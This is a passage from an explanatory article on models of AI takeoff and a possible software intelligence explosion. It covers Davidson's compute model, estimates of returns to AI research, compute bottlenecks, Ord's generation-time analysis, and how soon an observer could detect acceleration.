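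Davidson's full model includes these two brakes and adds more ways for AI to speed up its own development. At each step, it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, how many tasks AI can automate, and how much that automation speeds up research and economic growth. A richer economy spends more on chips, and better chips and algorithms make the next training run larger. With his best-guess inputs, the takeoff lasts about twelve years if AI gives no help and five years if it does.

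Most of the acceleration comes late. Ten years before full automation, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.9 years in the median simulation. Two years before, it doubles every 1.2 years, and one year before, about every ten weeks. In Crox's version, the overall pace of progress also changes little until AI does more than 80% of AI research. If the model is right, slow progress while AI automates a third of research would not be evidence against much faster progress later.

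To allow for uncertainty, Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges he chose. He discarded combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. The median takeoff was then about three years.

| | Takeoff, 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Median date of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
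| AGI needs about 10³⁶ FLOP | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years | 2043 |
| AGI needs about 10³¹ FLOP | 0.5 years | 1.7 years | 6.1 years | 2033 |
| Davidson's own view | 0.3 years | 3 years | 20 years | |

His own view has a wider spread because of gaps in the model. The model assumes that AI improves smoothly, so he added some probability for a sudden jump that would take less than a year. It also leaves out the time needed to collect data and deploy AI, so he lengthened the slower outcomes. The takeoff describes a change in what AI could do, and companies might take much longer to adopt it.

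A slow takeoff does not imply a late one. For the same AGI requirement, AI reaches the 20% mark earlier if the gap is wider, and has longer to help with the rest. For a requirement of 10³⁹ FLOP and a gap of six orders of magnitude, Davidson's model gives 2050, twelve years earlier than Cotra's. For 10³³ FLOP and a gap of three orders, it gives 2038, only five years earlier than Cotra's.

### GATE and the rest of the economy

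Davidson had to assume how fast investment would rise once companies recognized AI's potential, and he called these assumptions "hacky". Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) instead treats investment as a decision that depends on expected returns. It combines a compute-based account of AI progress with a model of economic growth in which people can consume output or invest it in chips, research and ordinary capital, and expanding any of these quickly costs extra.

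GATE can therefore estimate whether the gains from automation would justify the spending needed to reach it, whereas Davidson's model assumes an answer. If automation is near and valuable, it is worth investing heavily before it arrives. Real investors may not foresee automation, or may doubt that they themselves will profit from it, so GATE's spending path is better read as an estimate of what would be worthwhile than as a prediction of what companies will do.

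GATE's added economic modelling does not make the date of AGI any more certain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that GATE uses the same method as biological anchors to estimate how much effective compute AGI needs. If that estimate is wrong by several orders of magnitude, GATE will predict the wrong date for the automation of the economy, even if it models investment well.

### The inputs that matter most

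Davidson varied each input in turn between a cautious and an aggressive value. The training requirement for AGI affected takeoff speed most, followed by the size of the gap. A lower training requirement shortens the takeoff because the gap cannot be larger than the distance from today's AI to AGI, and because companies still using only a small share of the world's chips can cross much of the gap just by using more.

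The computing requirement is hard to estimate even without comparisons to the brain. Crox estimated that AI systems in late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. Crox then used Davidson's gap of six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% automation to place full automation at 2 × 10³² FLOP, thousands of times below Davidson's own figure of 10³⁶.

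| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's faster trends | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The lower requirement moves the date slightly more than five years of trend data do, and it depends on the 2.5% share, which Crox admits is hard to support with evidence. He considers anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. He gets full automation in 2026 in his aggressive scenario and 2035 in his conservative one, with an average of about 2030, when he varies this share, the gap and the trends together.

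Running an AI for longer can also make up for a smaller training run. Davidson cites an OpenAI experiment in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Allowing for this tradeoff brought his best-guess date for full automation forward by about five years. Companies began to use the tradeoff on a large scale in 2024 with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

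The next two inputs on Davidson's list are λ, the returns to research effort in the growth equation, and r, the returns to software research. He set r at 1.25, based on a shaky estimate of past spending and a rate of algorithmic progress that has since turned out to be much too low.

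## Whether automated AI research speeds up or fades

Davidson's value of 1.25 for r is close to the threshold of 1. When AI does all the research on its own software, each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. Researchers have since tried to estimate r from better data, and their results fall on both sides of 1.

### The condition for acceleration

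Economists have a standard equation for research, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 and which belongs to semi-endogenous growth theory. In this theory, the rate of progress depends on how much effort goes into research and on how much researchers have already found. For AI software, the equation is

dA/dt = c·A^(1−β)·E^λ

where A is the quality of the software, E is research effort and c is a constant. Doubling the effort multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ. If effort stays the same, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β, because researchers have already made the easier improvements.

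While people do the research, effort (E) grows only as fast as companies can hire. For software quality (A) to keep growing at a constant percentage rate, E^λ must grow as fast as A^β, so effort must double once for every r = λ/β doublings of A. If r = 2, for example, one doubling of effort is enough for two doublings of software quality.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Better software either lets the same computers run more AI researchers or makes each of them more capable, so Chan and colleagues assume that effort rises in proportion to A. They call this assumption potentially questionable for gains in capability, since nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a cleverer one is worth. With E = kA, the equation becomes

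dA/dt = c·k^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation introduced earlier, with ε = λ − β. Effort now doubles every time A doubles. If r is above 1, steady progress requires less than a doubling of effort, so progress speeds up. If r is below 1, it requires more than a doubling, so progress slows down.

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three areas of AI. These give r of about 1.39 and ε of 0.39, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last (2^(−0.39) ≈ 0.76). For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. The table compares their λ with two lower values.

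| λ | β | r | Successive doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, … | 1.5 years |
| 1.01 | 1.01 | 1 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, … | 3.8 years |
| 0.80 | 1.01 | 0.79 | 4.5, 5.2, 6.0, 7.0, … | 7.9 years |

In the top row, the doublings take 19 months in total, at which point the model reaches infinity. Li and colleagues calculate this date but don't offer it as a forecast. They also show that the total falls to 16.65 months if the 4.5 months describes the initial pace rather than the actual length of the first doubling. Chan and colleagues stop the calculation at about 17 months, when progress is ten times as fast as today. By then the next doubling takes 12 days, far less than the three months needed to train a new leading model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that growth towards infinity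 is harder to achieve than models of this kind suggest.

Fading is not the same as stopping. In the bottom row, software still improves a thousandfold in under eight years.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how soon. Halving both λ and β leaves r unchanged but delays the singularity from 19 months to 36. The value of 1.40 for λ is also surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers overnight would make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate some of each other's work.

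The example also leaves out the jump in research effort when AI takes over. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher one working day. If expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's systems, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading companies now employ thousands. With λ = 1.40, even a thousandfold jump in effort would make progress about 16,000 times as fast, and the first doubling would take 12 minutes.

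Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the equation sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. But even infinitely many brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists designed the equation for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year, so it may be a poor guide when they grow by orders of magnitude.

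### Estimating r from past research

If software has improved at a steady rate, r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Estimating r therefore requires only two trends, though both are hard to measure.

Computer chips are a useful comparison. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that maintaining Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971. Ideas have become harder to find, but research effort doubled only about four times while the transistor count doubled some twenty times, so r is about 5. If research effort had grown as fast as the transistor count, progress would have accelerated enormously. For researchers alone, r would be lower, because Bloom's team counted all research spending, including equipment.

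Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, made this comparison for several areas of machine learning and computer science, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. In image recognition, for example, the computation needed to run a system at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If the number of researchers took longer than that to double, r was above 1. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, and that fully automated research could produce far better AI within months on the same hardware.

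A survey of estimation methods by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) covers similar ground. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), both studies imply that past software progress can't sustain acceleration without another feedback loop. In the equation, this means β is above zero, so automated research has to overcome a tendency for progress to slow.

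Chan and colleagues took their numbers from Ho and Whitfill, who counted published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and compared the counts with estimates of software progress in each field. The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields extend below 1, and the widest of the three runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

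The number of papers is a crude measure of research effort. Language models use residual connections, which came partly from computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out the vision researchers who helped develop them. Counting all computer vision papers would add many that never helped language models. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

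So they tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's spending on computation and its staff numbers since late 2022. Each year, computation grew about 3.7-fold, staff 2.3-fold and software efficiency about threefold. They guess that computation makes up two thirds of research spending, which means research effort grew slightly faster than software efficiency and r is about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues also count computation as a research input and get an r of 1, because they estimate that effort and efficiency have both tripled each year.

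Much of the disagreement about r is therefore about what counts as research effort. If effort is measured by counting papers, researchers get credit for progress that may have depended on rapidly growing computation. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make r too high for a period when computation grows slowly. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as further training and better tools, and including them would raise r.

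The other big gap in these estimates is intelligence itself. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would probably have little effect on the world. If one much better researcher is worth more than a crowd of mediocre ones, effort may grow more than proportionally with A, which would make r effectively higher. But if A should measure intelligence rather than efficiency, it has probably grown more slowly than these estimates assume, and r is lower.

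### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

The condition r > 1 is enough for a software explosion only if more thinking alone can sustain research. AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computation in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A software explosion would have to happen within months on roughly the same stock of chips.

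How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, the quantity Nordhaus used to ask whether information could replace labour. Here it describes how easily extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists often combine two inputs with this formula, shown here with equal weights:

F = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is computation for experiments, L is research labour and F is the effective research input. The elasticity of substitution between K and L is 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is below zero, the elasticity is below 1 and the fixed input limits F. If K and L start equal, unlimited labour can raise F by a factor of at most 2^(−1/ρ). The table applies this limit, assuming that the rate of progress is proportional to F.

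| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Greatest speed-up from unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | No limit |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson also gets a maximum speed-up of about 30 times for ρ = −0.2. At that pace, a year of progress takes 12 days. A compute bottleneck could therefore still allow a very large burst of progress. It would prevent indefinite acceleration, because once effective effort stops growing, ideas keep getting harder to find and progress slows. How far software gets before then depends on ρ, and Davidson quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate.

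Ho and Whitfill consider the case of ρ = 0, known as Cobb–Douglas. Here fixed computation puts no ceiling on research, but labour counts only in proportion to its share of research, which they put at about a third. That divides every estimate of r by three and brings all the central estimates below 1. Only the top of the range for language models stays above 1.

This correction lowers r in the example from 1.39 to 0.46. The first four doublings then take 4.5, 6.6, 9.6 and 13.9 months, and a thousandfold improvement takes about 35 years instead of 18 months. Both calculations use the same historical estimates of λ and β.

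Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in 2025, using changes in the price of computation relative to researchers' pay. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. A central uncertainty is how large experiments have to be. If small tests show which ideas will work in large models, a fixed stock of chips can run a great many tests. If useful tests have to grow with the largest training runs, the same chips can run fewer and fewer. In that case, Chan and colleagues write, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion isn't possible.

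Eth and Davidson hope that better algorithms will make experiments cheaper, but this works only if the necessary experiments don't also get larger. An algorithm that halves the cost of training also lets a company train, for the same money, a model that would previously have cost twice as much. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to that model, they will cost as much as before.

There are better replies. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might learn to do this more reliably. It could also choose experiments more carefully or find improvements that need no experiments. The ratio of computation to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude as AI has developed, yet neither has become a hard limit. This is evidence against ρ being far below zero, though it is weaker if only tests near the size of the largest models count.

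Some evidence suggests that gains in algorithmic efficiency depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others that found algorithms for initial training became about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at the largest. Improvements that help only very large models would be less useful if computing power stopped growing. But researchers may have found those improvements because companies kept building larger models and wanted methods that suited them. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers might have looked for different methods.

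Computation also contributes to AI progress directly, by allowing larger training runs. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software accounts for half of recent progress and computation for the rest. If so, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep AI progress at its recent pace once computation stopped growing.

Computing power will keep growing because better AI earns money, which companies spend on chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), which Davidson wrote with three economists, treats this as a second feedback loop that can reinforce the one within AI research. Together, the two loops can make growth explosive even if neither is strong enough alone, though the economic loop is slower.

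### Progress that spreads unevenly

AI may improve some parts of its own development and not others, which a single number for A can't show. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half of the computation. If AI cuts the computation for one step to almost nothing but can't improve the other, total efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is better at problems where it can check an answer quickly. Making existing code run faster is one such problem, but a better basic design for a model is much harder to check.

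AI might also become extremely good at optimising algorithms, which is enough to sustain the loop, while its broader usefulness improved slowly. Gains in software efficiency would then accelerate with little effect on the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to easily checked work is more likely in the near term than a general one, but they allow that a narrow system might discover a much more efficient way to learn and so bring about broader progress.

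A shortage of data could slow AI progress in some fields more than others. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, however, models can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. AI research partly allows this, since an AI system can change code and measure the result. Biology allows it much less, because physical tests are slow, expensive and noisy.

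### Sceptics of the loop

Concerns about diminishing returns predate attempts to measure them. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) observed that AI systems often improve quickly at first and then become very hard to improve further. He gave the example of a system that improves itself forever but gains only half as much each time. If its first gain is half of its original intelligence, it never exceeds twice that original level.

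Walsh's example is more pessimistic than r < 1. In the equation, software with a low r still improves without limit, though more and more slowly, while his example has a built-in ceiling. Walsh doesn't show where a ceiling for AI would be, but his example proves that a system can improve itself forever and still gain only a limited amount.

Walsh's objection about "meta-intelligence" has held up less well. He argued that being better at a task doesn't make a system better at improving its own ability, and noted that deep learning had become good at recognising speech without improving deep learning. That was true in 2016. Ten years later, Anthropic reports that AI writes over 80% of its approved code, and Chan and colleagues cite AI systems that have beaten human experts on an AI safety research problem. These systems still fail at some research tasks that experienced people can complete.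 Walsh did expect superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but he thought people might have to do much of the programming themselves.

In 2026 the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had sped up but that each further unit of it required more research spending than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely than if ideas were getting easier to find, but it shows only that β is above zero, which Eth and Davidson also accept. Ideas became harder to find in chip design too, yet r there was about 5. To show that the loop fades, a sceptic has to show that the difficulty grows faster than the AI workforce can make up for it.

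### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to test the loop as it stood in September 2026, without assuming full automation. They asked whether a better model raises research effort enough to produce an even better one at the same pace or faster, with no increase in staff or computation.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, each doubling of training computation has gone with a gain of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. With r = 1, each doubling of software efficiency has to double research effort to keep progress from fading. A 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, which is roughly a 15% increase per point.

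The estimate of the actual gain comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model. A fourfold gain over 16 points is one doubling every eight points, or about 9% per point. The loop therefore had a little over half the strength it would need to sustain an acceleration.

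Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and it is easy to reverse.

- **Faster software progress.** They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. A newer estimate, which they also cite, is ten times. If research effort still tripled, r would be 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7.5% a point, and 9% would be enough.
- **A recent rise.** If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight of the 16 points, it amounts to 19% a point, which is above the original threshold.
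- **A smaller share for people.** Engineers' work is only part of research. If staff account for a third of the total input, making them four times as productive raises total effort by about 59%, or 3% a point, which is far too little.
- **Exaggeration.** The engineers judged their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold is very likely too high.

They believe the effect of each point is growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. OpenAI's use of computation is consistent with this belief. The company said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows how valuable OpenAI thinks the work is, but not how much it has sped up research.

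Chan and colleagues similarly write that productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. Their case that r is above 1 likewise relies on Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates fall below 1 when they account for scarce computation. Chan and colleagues discuss computation separately and call the evidence on it mixed.

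They conclude only that there is a coherent route to a software-driven explosion that is consistent with the existing evidence, though they think the stakes justify urgent preparation. They give no probability, but Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that they regard such an explosion as far from certain. They also expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as AI approaches the limits of computation and physics, so any acceleration would be temporary even if they are right about the present.

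AI companies could provide much of the missing evidence. Outsiders don't know how the companies divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI. Ho and Whitfill had to guess the share that goes to computation, and both their second estimate of r and their correction for scarce computation depend on it. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also propose testing whether improvements in small models carry over to large ones, which is expensive because it eventually requires training a model at full scale. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computation, and with both.

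## How cycle length and chance change the outcome

The equation behind these estimates treats AI progress as continuous, so each gain in software immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a new model before the model can help with research, and the timing of discoveries is unpredictable. In August 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord examined how these delays change the mathematics. Li and colleagues added chance to the equation in October.

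### Doublings that get shorter

Ord uses an old thought experiment to show why timing matters. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI then takes over their work. After two years computers are twice as fast, so the AI engineers running on them do the next two years' work in one year. The next doubling takes six months, and the one after that takes three. Infinitely many doublings fit into 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

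The idea comes from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, though in his own equations AI joins the human researchers instead of replacing them:

dc/dt = R·x
d(ln x)/dt = a·c

Here c is the size of the research community, human and artificial, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is yearly spending. The constant a is 0.173, which gives Solomonoff's four-year halving of computing prices if the community doesn't grow. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would match the computer science community, and at his rate of progress their total price would fall to $100 million by 2025. If spending then continued at $10 million a year, c would reach infinity about 11 years later, around 2036. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and claimed only that the community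 would probably grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. The date also depended on somebody finding a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could take from one to fifty years.

The thought experiment assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Chip research has become harder, but not by enough to change the outcome much. With r at about 5, the figure for Moore's law, each doubling needs about 15% more work than the one before. Each doubling then takes 43% less time than the last instead of 50% less, and the singularity comes after 4.7 years instead of 4. A much bigger problem is that engineers who think a thousand times faster still have to wait for somebody to build the chips.

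### When a singularity is possible

Ord's answer depends on the generation time, the length of one round of improvement. He proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times shrink fast enough that all of them together add up to a finite length of time.
- The gains from all the rounds together add up to infinity.

Exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the rounds take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, they keep getting shorter, but their total length grows without limit. It passes 5 years at the 83rd round and 10 years at the 12,367th. There is therefore no singularity, however large the improvement in each round. Ord combines this schedule with a rule that multiplies A by 2^A every round. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits, all within 25 months, but it is finite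 at every date.

If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, the total time is finite. There is then a singularity even if the gains shrink from round to round as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. But the total time is about 100 years, so whether a curve has a singularity is a poor guide to how fast AI would improve over the next decade.

If each round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A can't reach infinity by then. Growth can still be far faster than exponential. Suppose a round takes three months and adds A² to A, which is the step-by-step version of the growth equation with ε = 1. In the continuous version, if A starts at 1, it reaches infinity after three months.

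| Months | A with three-month rounds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 42 |
| 12 | 1,806 |
| 15 | 3.3 million |
| 18 | 10.7 trillion |

Ord warns against confusing generation time with doubling time, which also depends on how much each round achieves. In the table, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at three months. Each three-month training run would have to improve the software nearly 200-fold to keep up the 12-day doublings at the end of Chan and colleagues' calculation.

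Li and colleagues found the same effect by a different method. They kept the equation continuous but made research effort depend on the software of some months earlier, because improvements take time to deploy. Any fixed delay removes the singularity, whatever the value of r. With a delay of three months and r = 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that stage, software would go from a million times better than at the start to a trillion times better in about 6.4 months.

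Their proof applies only if all the feedback passes through the delay, and some loops in AI development are very short. Ord's examples range from decades (a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips) to months (better training methods) to seconds (better scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions). He argues that the shortest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. A model that keeps rewriting its own scaffolding would soon run out of improvements unless the model itself changed. His argument is plausible, but he has no measurements of how short each loop could become.

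### From human pace to machine pace

Ord sketches what would happen if each round of improvement had a minimum length and multiplied A by roughly the same factor. While people do the research, A grows exponentially. Growth is super-exponential only while AI is taking over the research, because the rounds are getting shorter. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again but at a much higher rate. Eventually improvements run out and A levels off.

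Suppose, for illustration, that a round takes 13 weeks and improves A by 20%. At that pace, A roughly doubles every year. Now suppose AI makes each round 10% shorter than the last. Without a floor on round length, infinitely many rounds fit into 130 weeks, so the singularity comes after two and a half years. With a floor of one week, A follows the same path for the first two years and four months. After that there are 52 rounds a year, and A grows about 13,000-fold each year. Someone who fitted a curve to the first two years of data could not tell which case applied.

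The height of the plateau is just as uncertain. Ord lists several limits that might stop an explosion early, such as those of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Weaknesses in the AI that started the process could also end it early. Forecasters often assume instead that it would continue until AI reached the limits of intelligence itself.

Ord acknowledges that none of this makes the outcome safe. Even if AI only made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

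### What the curve measures

All these models need a number that rises as AI improves, and researchers don't agree on which number to use. Ord gives the example of chess programs. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 50 points every year improves in a straight line on this scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent rise by a third every year, which is exponential growth. Both descriptions are correct because Elo is a logarithm of the odds.

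The choice of scale also affects whether growth looks super-exponential. Suppose A grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this continues, A follows roughly e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months. That is super-exponential, but the logarithm of A is 0.05t², which grows more slowly than an exponential. A has no singularity, so rising growth rates alone don't show that growth is hyperbolic. The choice of scale doesn't affect whether there is a singularity, since A and its logarithm either both reach infinity or both stay finite.

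Other scales can produce a singularity from ordinary progress. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a chess program whose ability rises steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. If its score is 1/(1 − ability), an ability of 0.9 scores 10 and an ability of 0.99 scores 100. The score becomes infinite, which is a singularity, when the program reaches perfect play and has nothing left to learn about chess.

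Ord sees the same problem in measures of how long a system works before it makes a mistake, which go to infinity when its reliability reaches 100%. The METR time horizon, a measure of the length of task AI can complete, behaves similarly. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test but might still be poor at learning new things. Ord borrows the term "coordinate singularity" from physics. An early description of black holes contained an infinity at the hole's edge, and physicists took decades to show that it came from their choice of coordinates.

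The problem also applies to software efficiency and effective compute, the usual choices for A. Ord doubts that today's kind of system would excel at work that is hard to check, even with unlimited effective compute, so A could explode while AI stayed below human level at such work.

### Faster minds and more intelligent minds

Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence itself rises far beyond the human level. The four-year thought experiment describes a speed explosion, because its AI engineers do the same work in less time without becoming more intelligent.

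He imagines a simulated society running on ever faster computers. If everything in it speeds up equally, the inhabitants notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. People watching from outside see events speed up until they can no longer follow them. Neither group necessarily sees intelligence increase.

The result is different if the minds speed up but their surroundings don't. They have more time to think between events, so they should make better decisions. But they get less new information per hour of thought, and Hutter suspects there may be a limit to what thinking can achieve with a fixed amount of information. AI researchers who think quickly and then wait weeks for an experiment would be in this position.

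Speed alone might still keep the software loop going if ordinary researchers could find the necessary improvements given enough time. Speed is weaker evidence for superintelligence because, as Hutter remarks, people are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster.

Hutter also considers whether intelligence has a maximum. He uses a formal definition that scores an agent between 0 and 1 by its average performance over all the environments it might face, with more weight on simpler ones. A best possible agent exists in theory, though no computer could run it. Intelligence can't become infinite on this scale, but it could still rise far above ours. Hutter doubts that people are already close to the top, though he says he can't rule it out. Even if they are, a very small advantage might decide a contest between two agents.

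### When improvements arrive at random

Li and colleagues use the usual growth equation but let chance determine when each improvement arrives. Every improvement multiplies A by 1 + h, so h = 0.1 means a 10% gain. The average wait for the next one is proportional to 1/A^ε, so it falls as A rises. The actual wait can be much shorter or longer than average, and a long wait so far doesn't make an improvement more likely to arrive soon.

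The date of the explosion, when A reaches infinity, is the sum of all these waits. Each wait is random, so the sum can vary. The table uses ε = 0.39, as in the example by Chan and colleagues, and a starting pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months.

| Size of each improvement | Average time to the explosion | 90% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 | Almost zero |
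| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

Lucky and unlucky waits largely cancel out when progress consists of many small steps, but the first wait matters most when there are only a few large ones. With tenfold improvements, the first wait lasts 15 months on average, more than half of the total. Chance affects only the date of an explosion, because in this model one is still certain if r is above 1 and impossible if it isn't.

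As the date approaches, the uncertainty about it shrinks in calendar time but stays the same as a share of the time left. This is because each improvement shortens all the later waits by the same factor, so the remaining process is a smaller copy of the whole. If each improvement doubles A, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. That range is 2.1 to 7.1 months when software doubles every month, and 2.1 to 7.1 weeks when it doubles every week.

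Suppose a government needs twelve months to put safeguards in place and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the explosion. It has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The example begins at 4.5 months, so the government would already be too late for a 95% chance.

These ranges assume that the forecaster knows ε exactly. Chan and colleagues mention a 90% interval for r of about 0.73 to 2.09. For illustration, Li and colleagues turned this interval into a probability distribution, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median time to the explosion, leaving out the randomness of the waits, is 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average is infinite, because the explosion takes enormously long when r is barely above 1. Uncertainty about r therefore adds much more to the chance of a late explosion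 than the randomness of discoveries does.

### How soon an observer could tell

Someone watching the improvements arrive would want to know whether they were speeding up or coming at a steady rate with random gaps. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements, n, an observer would have to see:

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3), where ℓ = ε·ln(1 + h)

The quantity ℓ measures how much each improvement raises the rate at which the next ones arrive. The value of z depends on the error rates the observer will accept. If those are a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real acceleration, z is 1.645 and the numerator is 3.19.

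With ε = 0.39 and improvements of 10%, ℓ is 0.39 × 0.0953, or 0.0372. Raising this to the power 2/3 gives 0.111, so n is about 29. With improvements of 1%, ℓ is 0.00388 and n is about 129. The formula is an approximation for small ℓ, and the exact minimum is one higher in both cases.

The power of 2/3 arises because the evidence builds up slowly at first. Early waits are almost the same length under steady and accelerating progress, and the difference grows with every improvement. The total evidence after n improvements grows roughly as ℓ²n³, so if ℓ is eight times smaller, it takes only four times as many improvements to gather the same evidence.

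| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Growth in A by then | Average time taken | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6 times | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 17 times | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 512 times | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000 times | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

Small improvements give the most warning, because 130 of them arrive sooner than five large ones. If progress depends on rare breakthroughs, the observer becomes confident only when the explosion is nearly over.

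Li and colleagues made the test as easy for the observer as they could. The observer sees every improvement as it arrives and knows the original rate and the exact degree of acceleration to look for. The acceleration starts at the beginning of the record, and the observer makes a single decision after a number of improvements fixed in advance. Checking again after each improvement would produce more false alarms. If the original rate were unknown, the observer would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of improvements would be enough.

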